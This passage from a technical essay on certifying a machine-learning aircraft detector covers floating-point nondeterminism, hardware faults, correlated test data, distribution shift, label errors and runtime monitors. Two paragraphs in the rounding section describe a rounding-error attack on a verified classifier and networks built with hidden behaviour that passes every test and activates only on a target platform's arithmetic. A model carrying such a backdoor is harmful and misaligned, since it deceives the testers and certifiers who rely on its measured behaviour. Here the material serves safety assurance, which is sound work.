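A matching fingerprint confirms that the aircraft carries the file the team measured. But the detector's rectangles also depend on the compiler, the driver and the chip, and sometimes on what the chip was doing a moment earlier. Premise 3 therefore requires the whole platform to behave in flight as it did during the measurement.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, argue that a record of a model's architecture, settings and weights, together with the dataset reserved for certification, is enough to rebuild the model and verify its performance. They consider only deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and they treat inference as a separate stage of verification. In theory, a network like the detector's is deterministic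 once its weights are frozen, but the team has to establish that this holds on a real chip.

### Which function each bound covers

The assumption by Cima and colleagues that the chip faithfully executes the model's graph matters more for some bounds than for others.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound depends most on the machine in service running what was measured. The version for neural networks covers networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but a chip that rounds after every operation computes a different function. Murray (2026) describes one difference in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Two nearly identical pictures get nearly identical outputs in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close the pictures are.

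A team can make an allowance for this. Suppose it can prove that rounding changes a confidence by at most 0.00001. Only tiles with a confidence that close to the detector's threshold of 0.5 can then get a different answer. If they make up a share $\rho$ of all tiles, then

$$E_{\text{out}}(\text{executed}) \;\le\; E_{\text{out}}(\text{abstract}) + \rho.$$

Bounds that count models, such as the compression bound, need a weaker assumption than the one Cima and colleagues make. A file of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ forms. If each form leads to exactly one function on the aircraft's chip, the chip can compute at most $2^b$ functions, however it rounds. The bound then applies to the functions the chip executes, provided the team fixed the platform before collecting the data and measured the error on that platform.

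A test-set bound doesn't even require a deterministic platform. Let $s$ stand for everything other than the tile that affects the answer, such as the chip's temperature or the contents of its memory. The platform computes $g(x, s)$, and test tile $i$ gets the score

$$Z_i = m\big(g(x_i, s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to these scores if the pairs $(x_i, s_i)$ are independent and have the same distribution in the test as in flight. If a chip gives a wrong answer at random 1 per cent of the time, the measured error includes those mistakes, but if it gives wrong answers only when cold, a test in a warm laboratory misses them. Cima and colleagues assume deterministic hardware for simplicity and write that this doesn't affect their conclusions. For the test-set bound, that is true only if $s$ varies in the same way in the test and in flight.

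| What varies | How the test can differ from flight | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sums | The library picks another routine | Fix the routine when building the software |
| Batch size | The test groups tiles differently | Use the same batches as in flight |
| Retained state | The test is short and starts afresh | Test in runs as long as a flight |
| Temperature | The laboratory is warm | Repeat the test at the extremes |
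| Hardware faults | The tested chip is new and intact | Check the hardware during flight |
| Compiler or driver | Somebody updates it after the test | Freeze the version or measure again |

### Rounding and batch size

Cima and colleagues write, in an appendix on Daedalean's experience with GPUs, that the search for the fastest version of an operation such as a convolution can take place at run time. If the search selects a different version in flight, that version may add the numbers in a different order and round differently. A team can avoid this by choosing the version when it builds the software, but that ties the software to one hardware configuration.

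Batch size can have the same effect. Services that run language models process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the service is. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason such services give different answers to the same request. The analysis found that a typical forward pass usually contains no operation whose result depends on the order in which parallel processors finish, although that unpredictable order had been a common explanation for the differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation on a single GPU.

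A language model amplifies small differences because it writes one token at a time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which rounding tips the choice from "eggs" to "butter", after which the rest of the text may change too. The same paper cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even with all deliberate randomness turned off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removed the variation that appeared with 16-bit formats.

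The detector makes a single pass over each tile, so its rounding differences can't build up in this way. But if the team tests tiles in batches of 256 to save time, while the aircraft processes the 54 tiles of one picture together, the difference in batch size may make the detector compute slightly different functions in testing and in flight. Quantisation helps, because sums of integers are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow. However, Cima and colleagues point out that quantised networks often switch back to floating-point numbers for some operations, and those operations still round.

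An early experiment showed that these differences can matter to a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no sufficiently small change to a picture alters a network's answer. They trained two small image classifiers and darkened each picture until the verifier only just accepted it. They then looked for the permitted change that left the network least certain, and added random changes of up to one five-millionth of the brightness range until rounding changed the network's answer.

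They tried this on 32 pictures for each of two classifiers, with five implementations of convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 came from the 64 cases that used a fast algorithm from the cuDNN library with larger rounding errors. The weights and the proof were the same throughout, so if a library had switched to this algorithm for speed, the proof would have become less reliable even though nobody had changed the model.

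Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only when the order or precision of the arithmetic matches a particular platform. Such a network could do well in every test on the training machines and then fail on the aircraft. A test on the aircraft's own computer would expose the hidden behaviour, unless a later compiler changed the arithmetic again. Someone would have to design such a network deliberately, though, and the generalisation argument already excludes a malicious trainer.

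Murray found a milder problem in networks with ordinary weights. He used a verifier that calculates exactly and has been proved correct. It wrongly certified some images, but only against changes thousands of times smaller than those that matter in practice. At the usual size of change, his search found no wrong certificate for any test image. He then altered a digit classifier by adding a million to an intermediate result and cancelling it in the next layer, which magnified the rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had wrong certificates.

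These attacks matter less for the test-set bound than for a proof. They rely on finding inputs extremely close to a boundary, where few randomly chosen tiles fall. The bound limits the average error, which rounding usually changes very little.

### Rare faults and faults that last

Suppose a fault in the chip's logic spoils the result for one tile in a million. A test on 20,000 tiles misses it with probability

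$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{20{,}000} \;\approx\; e^{-0.02} \;\approx\; 0.98.$$

In flight, at 324 tiles a second, the fault occurs every 51 minutes on average. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the fault adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, and a test of this size has a margin of about one percentage point. The fault may do no harm if the tracker discards a single stray detection.

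The situation is much worse if the fault lasts. Suppose the same rare tile corrupts a value in memory, which then stays wrong until somebody restarts the computer. The 20,000-tile test takes about a minute and will almost certainly finish before this happens. On a three-hour flight, the computer processes 3.5 million tiles, so the fault has a 97 per cent chance of occurring, and on average 72 per cent of the tiles come after it. The team's 20,000 scores are accurate, but they all come from a computer that had just started.

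Hardware can cause a lasting fault even when no tile is unusual. The weight of 0.3 from the earlier quantisation example is stored as the integer 38. If its highest bit flips, the chip reads −90, which converts back to about −0.71. The file on disk is unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches. To catch such faults, the aircraft's computer can recompute the fingerprint of the weights in its working memory. It can also process a stored tile with a known output once a second, using less than 1 per cent of its capacity. Neither check would find the fault that spoils one tile in a million.

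A team can look for rare faults without labels, because it only needs to know whether the chip computes what it should. It runs the same tiles through the chip and an independent reference implementation, then compares the outputs. If three million tiles show no difference, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the chip departs from the reference on fewer than one tile in a million. The comparison works best for integer arithmetic, where the outputs should match exactly. With floating-point numbers, the team has to allow a tolerance, and can miss a fault that changes the output by less than that.

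### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a platform can go wrong while the model's weights stay the same. The company runs its language model Claude on three kinds of chip. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers.

The first fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, but a routine change to load balancing raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration, sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer.

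The third fault was in a compiler. Before choosing the next token, the software finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used an approximate routine to do this quickly. The compiled routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Engineers exposed the fault when they removed an earlier workaround for a different problem. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on, so measuring such a fault can change the result.

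Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users first. It says its evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model normally answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points.

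An average would also have hidden that the first fault affected some users much more than others. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so a fault that was rare overall could spoil a whole session. Similarly, a lasting memory fault can affect a whole flight, even if such faults are rare across all flights.

Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The routing fault has no close counterpart on an aircraft, because the aircraft's computer isn't shared by thousands of unrelated users and its software changes far less often. The compiler fault does have a close counterpart, because an aircraft's detector is also compiled and may also run in batches.

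### Why Daedalean avoided GPUs

EASA and Daedalean left the appendix on GPUs out of the 2021 edition for confidentiality. According to Cima and colleagues' project page, they added it in January 2024. The appendix explains why Daedalean preferred FPGAs, configurable chips whose logic the developer has to verify. Several of those reasons bear directly on premise 3.

First, a chip may store wrong values outside the temperatures for which its manufacturer validated it. In a digital circuit, a signal has to stay steady for a short time after each tick of the clock, and at those temperatures the next signal may arrive too early. In the cold, the clock may also run at an unexpected frequency or fail to start. Many chips adjust their own voltage and speed as they warm up, and some advanced designs may detect failing operations and repeat them, which makes their timing hard to predict.

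Two GPUs sold as the same product may also differ. Large chips often have small defects, so manufacturers disable the affected parts and sell the chips with the remaining parts working. The disabled parts differ between chips, so data take different routes and timing varies. Results from testing one chip may therefore not hold for the rest of the fleet.

Daedalean's other objections are about how little GPU manufacturers disclose. A GPU contains its own low-level software, about 650 kilobytes in one AMD design, which controls such things as power and work scheduling. Manufacturers treat this software as a trade secret. They rarely publish lists of known faults, and they may correct a driver without announcing it. Daedalean reports that it couldn't get enough information for more than the most basic safety analysis, even after signing the necessary agreements. It reverse-engineered and partly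 adapted one open-source driver, but couldn't finish the work.

A test-set bound can be valid even if nobody testing the system knows how the chip works, but secrecy makes it harder to show that the bound still applies. Without a list of known faults, a team can't tell whether its test included the conditions that trigger them. If the team doesn't know what the scheduling software reacts to, it can't be sure it tested the right range of $s$.

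The appendix gives the view of Daedalean, which had already chosen a different kind of chip. It dates from May 2021, so some of its complaints about suppliers may be out of date. It also includes some points in favour of GPUs. GPU cores mostly run the same small program in step on different data, and Daedalean thinks a team could build a good model of their timing if the programs are few and simple. It considers configuring a GPU to meet the guidance for multi-core processors hard but "not infeasible".

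### Deadlines and memory

The scoring rule $m$ compares an answer with a label, regardless of when the answer arrived. At six pictures a second, the detector has about 167 milliseconds for each one. If a picture takes 400 milliseconds, a correct answer still counts in a test on stored pictures, but in flight the detector would have missed two deadlines and the tracker would have had to run without its rectangles.

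A team could count every late answer as a mistake. This would help only if the computer carried its full flight load during the test. Even then, it would bound only the average rate of late answers, and late answers tend to come in runs. If another task blocks the detector for a second, the detector loses six pictures in a row, possibly while an aircraft is approaching.

Conventional verification finds the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on its hardware. Cima and colleagues require the inference environment to stay within limits on both this time and how much execution time varies. These limits affect the choice of model, because a network that always performs the same operations is easier to analyse than a recurrent network that produces a variable number of outputs. The recurrent network may be unsuitable where the limit is strict.

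Memory needs a similar analysis. A program that fails to release a little memory after each picture gives correct answers until memory runs out. Suppose it loses 10 kilobytes per picture and has 1 gigabyte to spare. It will run for 100,000 pictures, or about 4.6 hours at six pictures a second. A test of 20,000 tiles, or 370 pictures, would end long before the failure. An engineer can find the fault by reading the code or by recording memory use during a long run.

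The detector can also delay other software, even when its own output is perfect. According to the appendix, a GPU can take control of the connection to main memory and hold up the CPU, which runs the tracker. A team that measures only the detector's rectangles would not see that the tracker was running late.

### Testing on a slow computer

The detector's computer is fast enough to run a large test set, but one that processed one tile a second would need 11.6 days for a million tiles.

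The team can test a random subset instead. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tiles, so using a hundredth of the data makes it ten times as wide. At 95 per cent confidence, the one-sided margin is 0.12 percentage points with a million tiles and 1.2 points with 10,000, but the slow computer can process 10,000 in under three hours. The subset must be random because the first 10,000 tiles may all come from one sunny afternoon, in which case the result would apply only to similar afternoons.

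The team gets a better result by using both machines. It measures the error on all million tiles on a fast computer, then runs a random 10,000 of them on the aircraft's computer and counts how many scores differ. The error rate on the aircraft's computer can exceed the fast computer's by no more than the rate of differing scores. The figures below use 97.5 per cent confidence for each of the two rates, which gives 95 per cent overall.

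| Evidence | Addition to the measured error | Time on the slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tiles on the aircraft's computer | 0.12 points | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 tiles on the aircraft's computer | 1.2 points | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 on a fast computer, 10,000 compared, no scores differ | 0.17 points | 2.8 hours |
| The same, 20 scores differ | 0.44 points | 2.8 hours |

This is the weakest form of the carry-over route, in which the two machines agree only on average. It works well here because both machines run the same inference model, so few scores should differ. The limit would hold even if the fast computer made many mistakes in executing the model, because they would raise the measured error or the number of differing scores.

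Ten aircraft computers running the test in parallel would finish the full million tiles in just over a day, and the results would include some of the variation between individual chips.

### Updates and the meaning of a model file

A measurement applies to one combination of file, compiler, driver and chip. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists new GPU models, drivers and libraries among the changes that can alter numerical results. Aircraft stay in service for decades, but according to Daedalean, manufacturers maintain a GPU design for several years at best, so a team should expect at least one such change.

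After an update, the team can run the old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled pictures. If the outputs match exactly on three million tiles, the old measurement still applies, with an allowance of one mistake in a million. Otherwise, the team needs a new measurement. If the team reuses the test tiles for that, the same correction applies as for comparing several models on validation data.

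When two versions of a model disagree, engineers often can't tell from the exported ONNX file which one is wrong, because ONNX's definitions of operations sometimes lack critical details, as Valot and colleagues find. The definitions also change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions of the standard set of operations by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. A file therefore has to record which version of the set it uses, and the compiler has to use that version.

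Compliance testing was also limited in the format's early years. *Sionnx* (2019) criticises ONNX for relying on a few handwritten test cases per operation, and proposes a program that generates many more. Cima and colleagues suggest converting the model to the new format and back, then comparing the result with the original graph. This check catches a lost or altered weight, but it misses an error that the return conversion undoes, such as two parameters that both converters swap. It also doesn't test how any chip executes the graph.

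Valot and colleagues report that the SONNX working group has started to define a safety-related profile of ONNX, with more precise formal definitions of the operations. A test-set bound doesn't need such a profile while the platform stays the same, but the profile would help when the platform changes or when a team builds an independent reference. If it also fixed the order of the sums and the rounding, any difference between two compilers' results would mean that at least one of the compilers was faulty.

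## Whether the data stand for real operation

A precise file format and a frozen compiler determine what the detector computes for a given picture, but not which pictures the camera takes. Premise 4 requires the test data to represent operation and the metric to capture the hazard. According to Cima and colleagues, a crucial assumption is that the development data and the pictures in flight are independent samples from the distribution that describes the operating domain. The labels must also be correct, since the team identifies the detector's mistakes by comparing its output with them.

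A correctness proof of the learning software would not help with any of these conditions. Suppose a team had proved every program in its learning environment correct but had collected no pictures of helicopters over snow. The software would compute the right gradients for the pictures it received, but the detector might still miss every helicopter over snow. The test wouldn't reveal this, because the test data would also lack such pictures. The proof also wouldn't fix correlated frames, wrong labels or a badly chosen metric, because none of them is a fault in a program.

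### How much information a flight contains

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the tiles are independent, but if the detector misses a helicopter in front of a forest, it will probably miss it again in the next picture. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains that a time series contains less information than the same number of independent observations, because earlier observations partly predict later ones.

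In a first-order process, each error depends on the past only through the error before it, so errors $h$ frames apart have correlation $r^h$. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(E) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{h}{n}\Big)r^h\Big] \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For independent scores the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated frames are therefore worth only

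$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same formula, with $r$ written as $e^{-1/\tau}$, to correct for repeated observations in surveillance systems. With $r = 0.99$, a million frames carry the information of about 5,000. The detector's camera needs 46 hours to take those million frames, so it provides one independent frame every 33 seconds. At 95 per cent confidence, the Hoeffding margin would be 0.14 percentage points for a million independent frames, but it is 1.9 points for 5,000.

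The effective sample size describes how much the average varies, but putting it into Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give a valid guarantee for correlated data. To get one, statisticians cut the sequence into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and count each block as one example. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives a formula for a process that switches between two states. For a detector that is wrong on 3 per cent of frames, with the same correlation of 0.99, the blocks have to be 1,733 frames long. A million frames then contain only 577 blocks, and the Hoeffding margin for 577 examples is 5.7 points. Counting blocks wastes data, so the real uncertainty is probably closer to 1.9 points, but the team can't prove that without knowing more about the process. According to *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data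 Sequences* (2023), the coefficient that measures dependence in such bounds is often unknown and hard to estimate from the data.

A team can estimate the correlation between neighbouring frames from its own scores. Influences that change more slowly are harder to estimate because each flight supplies only one example of them. Suppose one flight in five is over snow, and the detector gets 11 per cent of tiles wrong on those flights and 1 per cent wrong on the rest. Its overall error rate is then 3 per cent. A team that records ten flights has an 11 per cent chance of seeing no snow, in which case it would measure an error rate of about 1 per cent, however many tiles it had.

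Tiles from one picture are also related, since they share the same light and lens. If the scores of any two have a correlation of 0.1, the 54 tiles in a picture give about as much information as nine independent ones.

The correlation does save labelling work. If the team labels only every 200th frame of the million, it gets 5,000 frames with a correlation of 0.13 between neighbours. By the formula above, these carry as much information as about 3,800 independent frames, which is about three-quarters of the information in the full million.

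Runs of errors are also a problem for the tracker, which premise 5 relies on to reduce the hazard. Suppose the tracker loses an aircraft after five missed frames in a row, and the detector misses it in 3 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the aircraft in any given five consecutive frames would be one in 41 million. With a correlation of 0.99, the probability is 2.9 per cent, almost the same as for a single frame.

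Cima and colleagues distinguish two causes of error. The network may have an isolated flaw, where changing a single pixel would give the right answer, so the next frame is probably fine. Or the aircraft may be in conditions that are harder or that the training data barely covered, in which case mistakes come in sequences. Common tracking methods assume uncorrelated errors, so Cima and colleagues want developers to reduce errors of the second kind as far as possible and to check the average error on subsets of the data.

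### When operation differs from the test data

If flights produce different tiles from those in the test, the error rate can change, but there is a limit to how much. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of a tile and its label $z$ under the test distribution $P$, and $q(z)$ its probability under the operational distribution $Q$. Let $s(z)$ be the model's score, between 0 and 1. Then

$$E_Q - E_P = \sum_z s(z)\big(q(z)-p(z)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{z:\,q(z)>p(z)}\big(q(z)-p(z)\big) = d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q).$$

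The inequality drops the negative terms and replaces the score in the others with its highest value, 1. The result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of tiles. The operational error therefore exceeds the test error by at most this distance.

The following example shows how the limit compares with an actual change.

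| Conditions | Share of test tiles | Share in operation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky behind the aircraft | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| Ground behind the aircraft | 15% | 35% | 8% |
| Light haze | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Average error | 3.0% | 6.3% | |

If only the shares differ, the total variation distance is 30 percentage points, so the formula gives an upper limit of 33 per cent for the operational error. The error actually rises to 6.3 per cent. The limit is higher because it must also hold for a model that is wrong on every tile that becomes more common and right on every tile that becomes rarer.

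A team rarely knows the distance. A tile of 512 by 512 colour pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so two collections of photographs have practically no identical tiles. Comparing them directly would give the maximum distance of 1 even if both came from the same flights. The team also needs to know the distance before the system enters service, when it has few or no operational pictures.

The team can estimate a smaller quantity by training a classifier to tell test tiles from tiles taken on early flights. If the classifier is right on 60 per cent of each kind, the distance is at least $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$, apart from sampling error. If it does no better than guessing, the team has learned only that this classifier found no difference. Poudel builds on an established measure of this type, which counts only differences that a given class of models can detect. To bound the operational error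 with this measure, the team also needs a term for how well any single model could do under both sets of conditions, which it can't estimate without labels from both. The sampling error also grows with the VC dimension, so the guarantee is useless for a large network.

Poudel tested a related approach on 25 years of share indices, dividing time into calm periods and crises. When the prediction used the actual share of crisis periods, the predicted penalty followed the real change in error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.729. An estimate based only on the training period did not correlate significantly with the real change. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Seasons are easier to forecast than a financial crisis, but a manufacturer doesn't necessarily know which customers will buy its detector or where they will fly.

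In an older example from image classification, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the old one. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.6 points for the old set and 1.4 for the new one, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Recht and colleagues attributed it to slightly harder pictures rather than to years of tuning models on the old set. Accuracy can fall this much even when researchers try to reproduce a dataset, so a team can't assume that its test flights match its customers' flights.

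Models with nearly the same test accuracy can also perform differently when the data shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures was nearly identical, but it varied much more on artificially distorted ones. The training data and the test had not settled which features the models should rely on, so the features they used depended on the seed.

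Cima and colleagues show a picture in which an aircraft detector marked a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training data included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. One detector might rely on that part's triangular shape and another on the helicopter's whole outline. Correct training software can produce either detector, and both could score equally well on test tiles without cones.

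### Wrong labels

Let $y$ be the right label for a tile, $\tilde y$ the label in the dataset, and $\eta$ the share of test tiles where they differ. A wrong label can change a tile's score by at most 1, and a right label doesn't change it at all. Averaging over the tiles gives

$$|\tilde E - E| \;\le\; \eta,$$

where $\tilde E$ is the error measured with the labels in the dataset and $E$ is the error the team would measure with perfect ones.

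If a detector's measured error is 3 per cent and 2 per cent of the test labels are wrong, its true error on the test set may be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the detector was right on every mislabelled tile, because the test counted those answers as mistakes. It is 5 per cent if the detector agreed with every wrong label, which is plausible when the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes.

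*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. An aviation team would presumably label more carefully than the makers of a public benchmark, but at a rate of 3.3 per cent, label errors would outnumber the quantised detector's measured mistakes.

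To estimate its own rate of wrong labels, the team can have a panel relabel a random sample of test tiles. If the panel finds 30 wrong labels among 3,000, the exact calculation gives an overall rate below about 1.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Adding this to the 4.0 per cent limit from the earlier example gives a combined limit of 5.4 per cent, with at least 94 per cent confidence. This assumes that the panel is always right. When the other aircraft is a speck a few pixels wide, a record of its actual position would be better evidence than the panel's judgement.

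Re-examining only the 60 tiles where the detector and the label disagree can only lower the measured error, because it leaves out tiles where both are wrong in the same way. If 20 of those 60 labels turn out to be wrong, the measured error falls from 3 to 2 per cent.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a test set has 20,000 tiles, of which 40 show an aircraft on a collision course, low against the ground. The detector misses 20 of these and makes 180 mistakes on the other tiles. Its error rate is 1 per cent, yet it misses half of the aircraft that are most important to detect.

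The bound is still true in this case. Hazardous mistakes occur on only 0.1 per cent of tiles, well below the measured error. But the safety assessment should consider how often the system misses a dangerous aircraft when there is one, and a rate per tile doesn't measure that. If a kind of tile makes up a share $w$ of the total, the error rate on that kind can be as high as $E_{\text{out}}/w$. With $w$ at 0.2 per cent, the team would have to reduce the average error below 0.002 per cent to be sure of an error below 1 per cent on the dangerous tiles.

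A better method is to test the dangerous tiles separately. By the exact calculation, 299 of them without a miss support a limit of 1 per cent on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. A random sample would need about 150,000 tiles to include that many, so the team would have to stage encounters between aircraft. The staged flights would have to represent real encounters, so flying one type of helicopter on a few sunny afternoons would not be enough. To support the same limit for 20 kinds of tile at once, the team needs 99.75 per cent confidence for each kind, which takes 597 tiles without a miss. Testing the total of about 12,000 tiles is feasible, but it covers only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

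The team can also change the score to count only dangerous mistakes or give them more weight. The test-set bound still applies if the team fixes the new score beforehand. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where calling a red light green is dangerous but calling a green light red only affects performance. EASA's MLEAP consortium lists unsuitable metrics among the common mistakes in machine-learning projects. It warns that standard measures such as precision describe the model's technical performance and may poorly reflect what the whole system requires.

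### Describing the operating domain

Developers can partly check representativeness by listing what varies in operation. For the detector, the list would include altitude, time of day, the other aircraft's size in the image and the background. They then compare the distribution of each factor in the data with the distribution they expect in flight.

Cima and colleagues add properties of the picture itself, such as brightness, contrast and the amount of fine texture. They can measure these separately in different parts of a picture, because an aircraft fills only a small part of it. A dark picture corrected to normal brightness may still contain less detail than one taken in good light.

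Such a list would have caught the problem in the folk tale of the tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. The pictures with and without tanks were taken at different times, which a simple table of time against tanks would have shown. The check can show that the pictures have the wrong distribution, but it cannot show that they have the right one, because they may differ from real operation in a property that nobody listed.

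MLEAP examined how well existing methods measure the completeness and representativeness of data. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence these qualities, from the definition of the operating domain to the development process. None of the methods it tested isolated even a subset of the factors, mostly because they were built for other purposes. The results for speech were not useful at all. For tables and images, the consortium found that the methods helped organise an assessment, but an expert still has to interpret the results.

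The consortium recommends using the description of the operating domain to decide which data to collect, and the trained model's mistakes to find where the data are still thin. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't give the team a number to use in place of the total variation distance.

### Weighting errors by how the system is used

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao, use it to combine separate error rates for small regions, or cells, of the input space. If cell $i$ occurs with probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ and the model fails there with probability $\lambda_i$, the overall failure probability is

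$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The weighted sum for the three conditions in the table above is 6.3 per cent. If a customer flies somewhere hazier, the team only has to change the weights. This works as long as the error rate within each region stays the same, which is doubtful for a region as broad as "ground behind the aircraft".

Dong and colleagues therefore use very small cells. Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They proceed in four steps:

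1. They find the smallest distance between two points with different labels, about 0.004, and divide the square into 62,500 cells of that width. All points in a cell should then have the same right answer.
2. They estimate how often each cell occurs by replacing every data point with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps.
3. They draw random points within each cell and count how often the model gives the wrong answer.
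4. They add up the weighted results and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

The method gives a failure probability of 0.49 per cent, although the model got 1.8 per cent of the test points wrong. Dong and colleagues take the low rate of failure within cells as a sign that the model is robust, meaning that small changes to a point rarely alter the model's answer. Part of the difference may instead arise from how the method treats cells that contain no data. The right label for these cells is unknown, so the method uses the model's own majority answer. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method therefore counts it as right throughout. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and hope that later research will relax it.

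Their upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence also looks too low. It is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give about 0.9 per cent with the variance they report. Either the published variance is a standard deviation, or the limit is wrong.

For pictures, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore train a network to compress each picture to a few numbers, then estimate the profile from those. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, they compressed pictures of 256 by 256 colour pixels to eight numbers and tested a random selection of cells. Eight numbers may be enough for six known objects in a water tank, but compressing the detector's pictures that far might lose the small, distant aircraft that matter.

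The method also assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. Dong and colleagues note that this may not hold, because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category. The profile makes the assumption about operation explicit and easy to update, but the team still has to check it against real flights.

### Tests aimed at known defects

Engineers who test conventional software often choose inputs that are likely to expose a fault, such as a zero where the program divides. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) applies this idea to test data. Testers pick a known type of weakness, measure whether the test data cover it, and add examples if the data don't. If the model's performance falls on the enlarged set, the new examples have exposed a weakness. The testers then move on to another type.

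One of their measures checks whether the data contain enough combinations of conditions. If ten conditions can each take four values, there are more than a million combinations of all ten, but only 720 pairs of values, which a team can realistically cover. The measure can suggest odd scenes, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so somebody has to judge which are likely enough to be worth collecting. Other measures add noise to the pictures or identify patterns of network activity that the test has not produced.

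Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a model that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks, starting from public datasets. Performance fell on both enlarged test sets, as intended. This shows that the original sets had missed some weaknesses, but not how many the enlarged sets still miss.

The enlarged test set is no longer a random sample of operation, so the team can't use its average error in Hoeffding's inequality. If 500 of 2,500 tiles are hand-picked hard cases, the average reflects the selection more than the conditions in flight. The team should keep two sets: a random one for the bound and a hand-picked one for finding defects. If it retrains the detector to repair a defect, it needs new examples of that defect to test the repair. Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested and propose a runtime monitor to catch them in service.

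### Recognising unfamiliar pictures in flight

A runtime monitor checks each picture before the aircraft relies on the detector's answer. It can compare brightness and other listed properties with the range in the development data. It can also use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and then reconstruct them. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct a picture poorly if it is unlike those in training, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Another option is to run several different models and treat disagreement as a warning, since their answers are likely to differ on unfamiliar input.

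Every such test wrongly rejects some ordinary pictures and misses some unfamiliar ones. Suppose the monitor rejects 1 per cent of ordinary pictures. At six pictures a second, it raises a false alarm every 17 seconds on average. If one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent, but they are not, because neighbouring pictures are so similar.

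The team can measure the monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary test pictures, but it can't measure the detection rate the same way because it has no random sample of the situations it failed to foresee. It can test the monitor on snow, smoke or a dirty lens, but the results apply only to those conditions.

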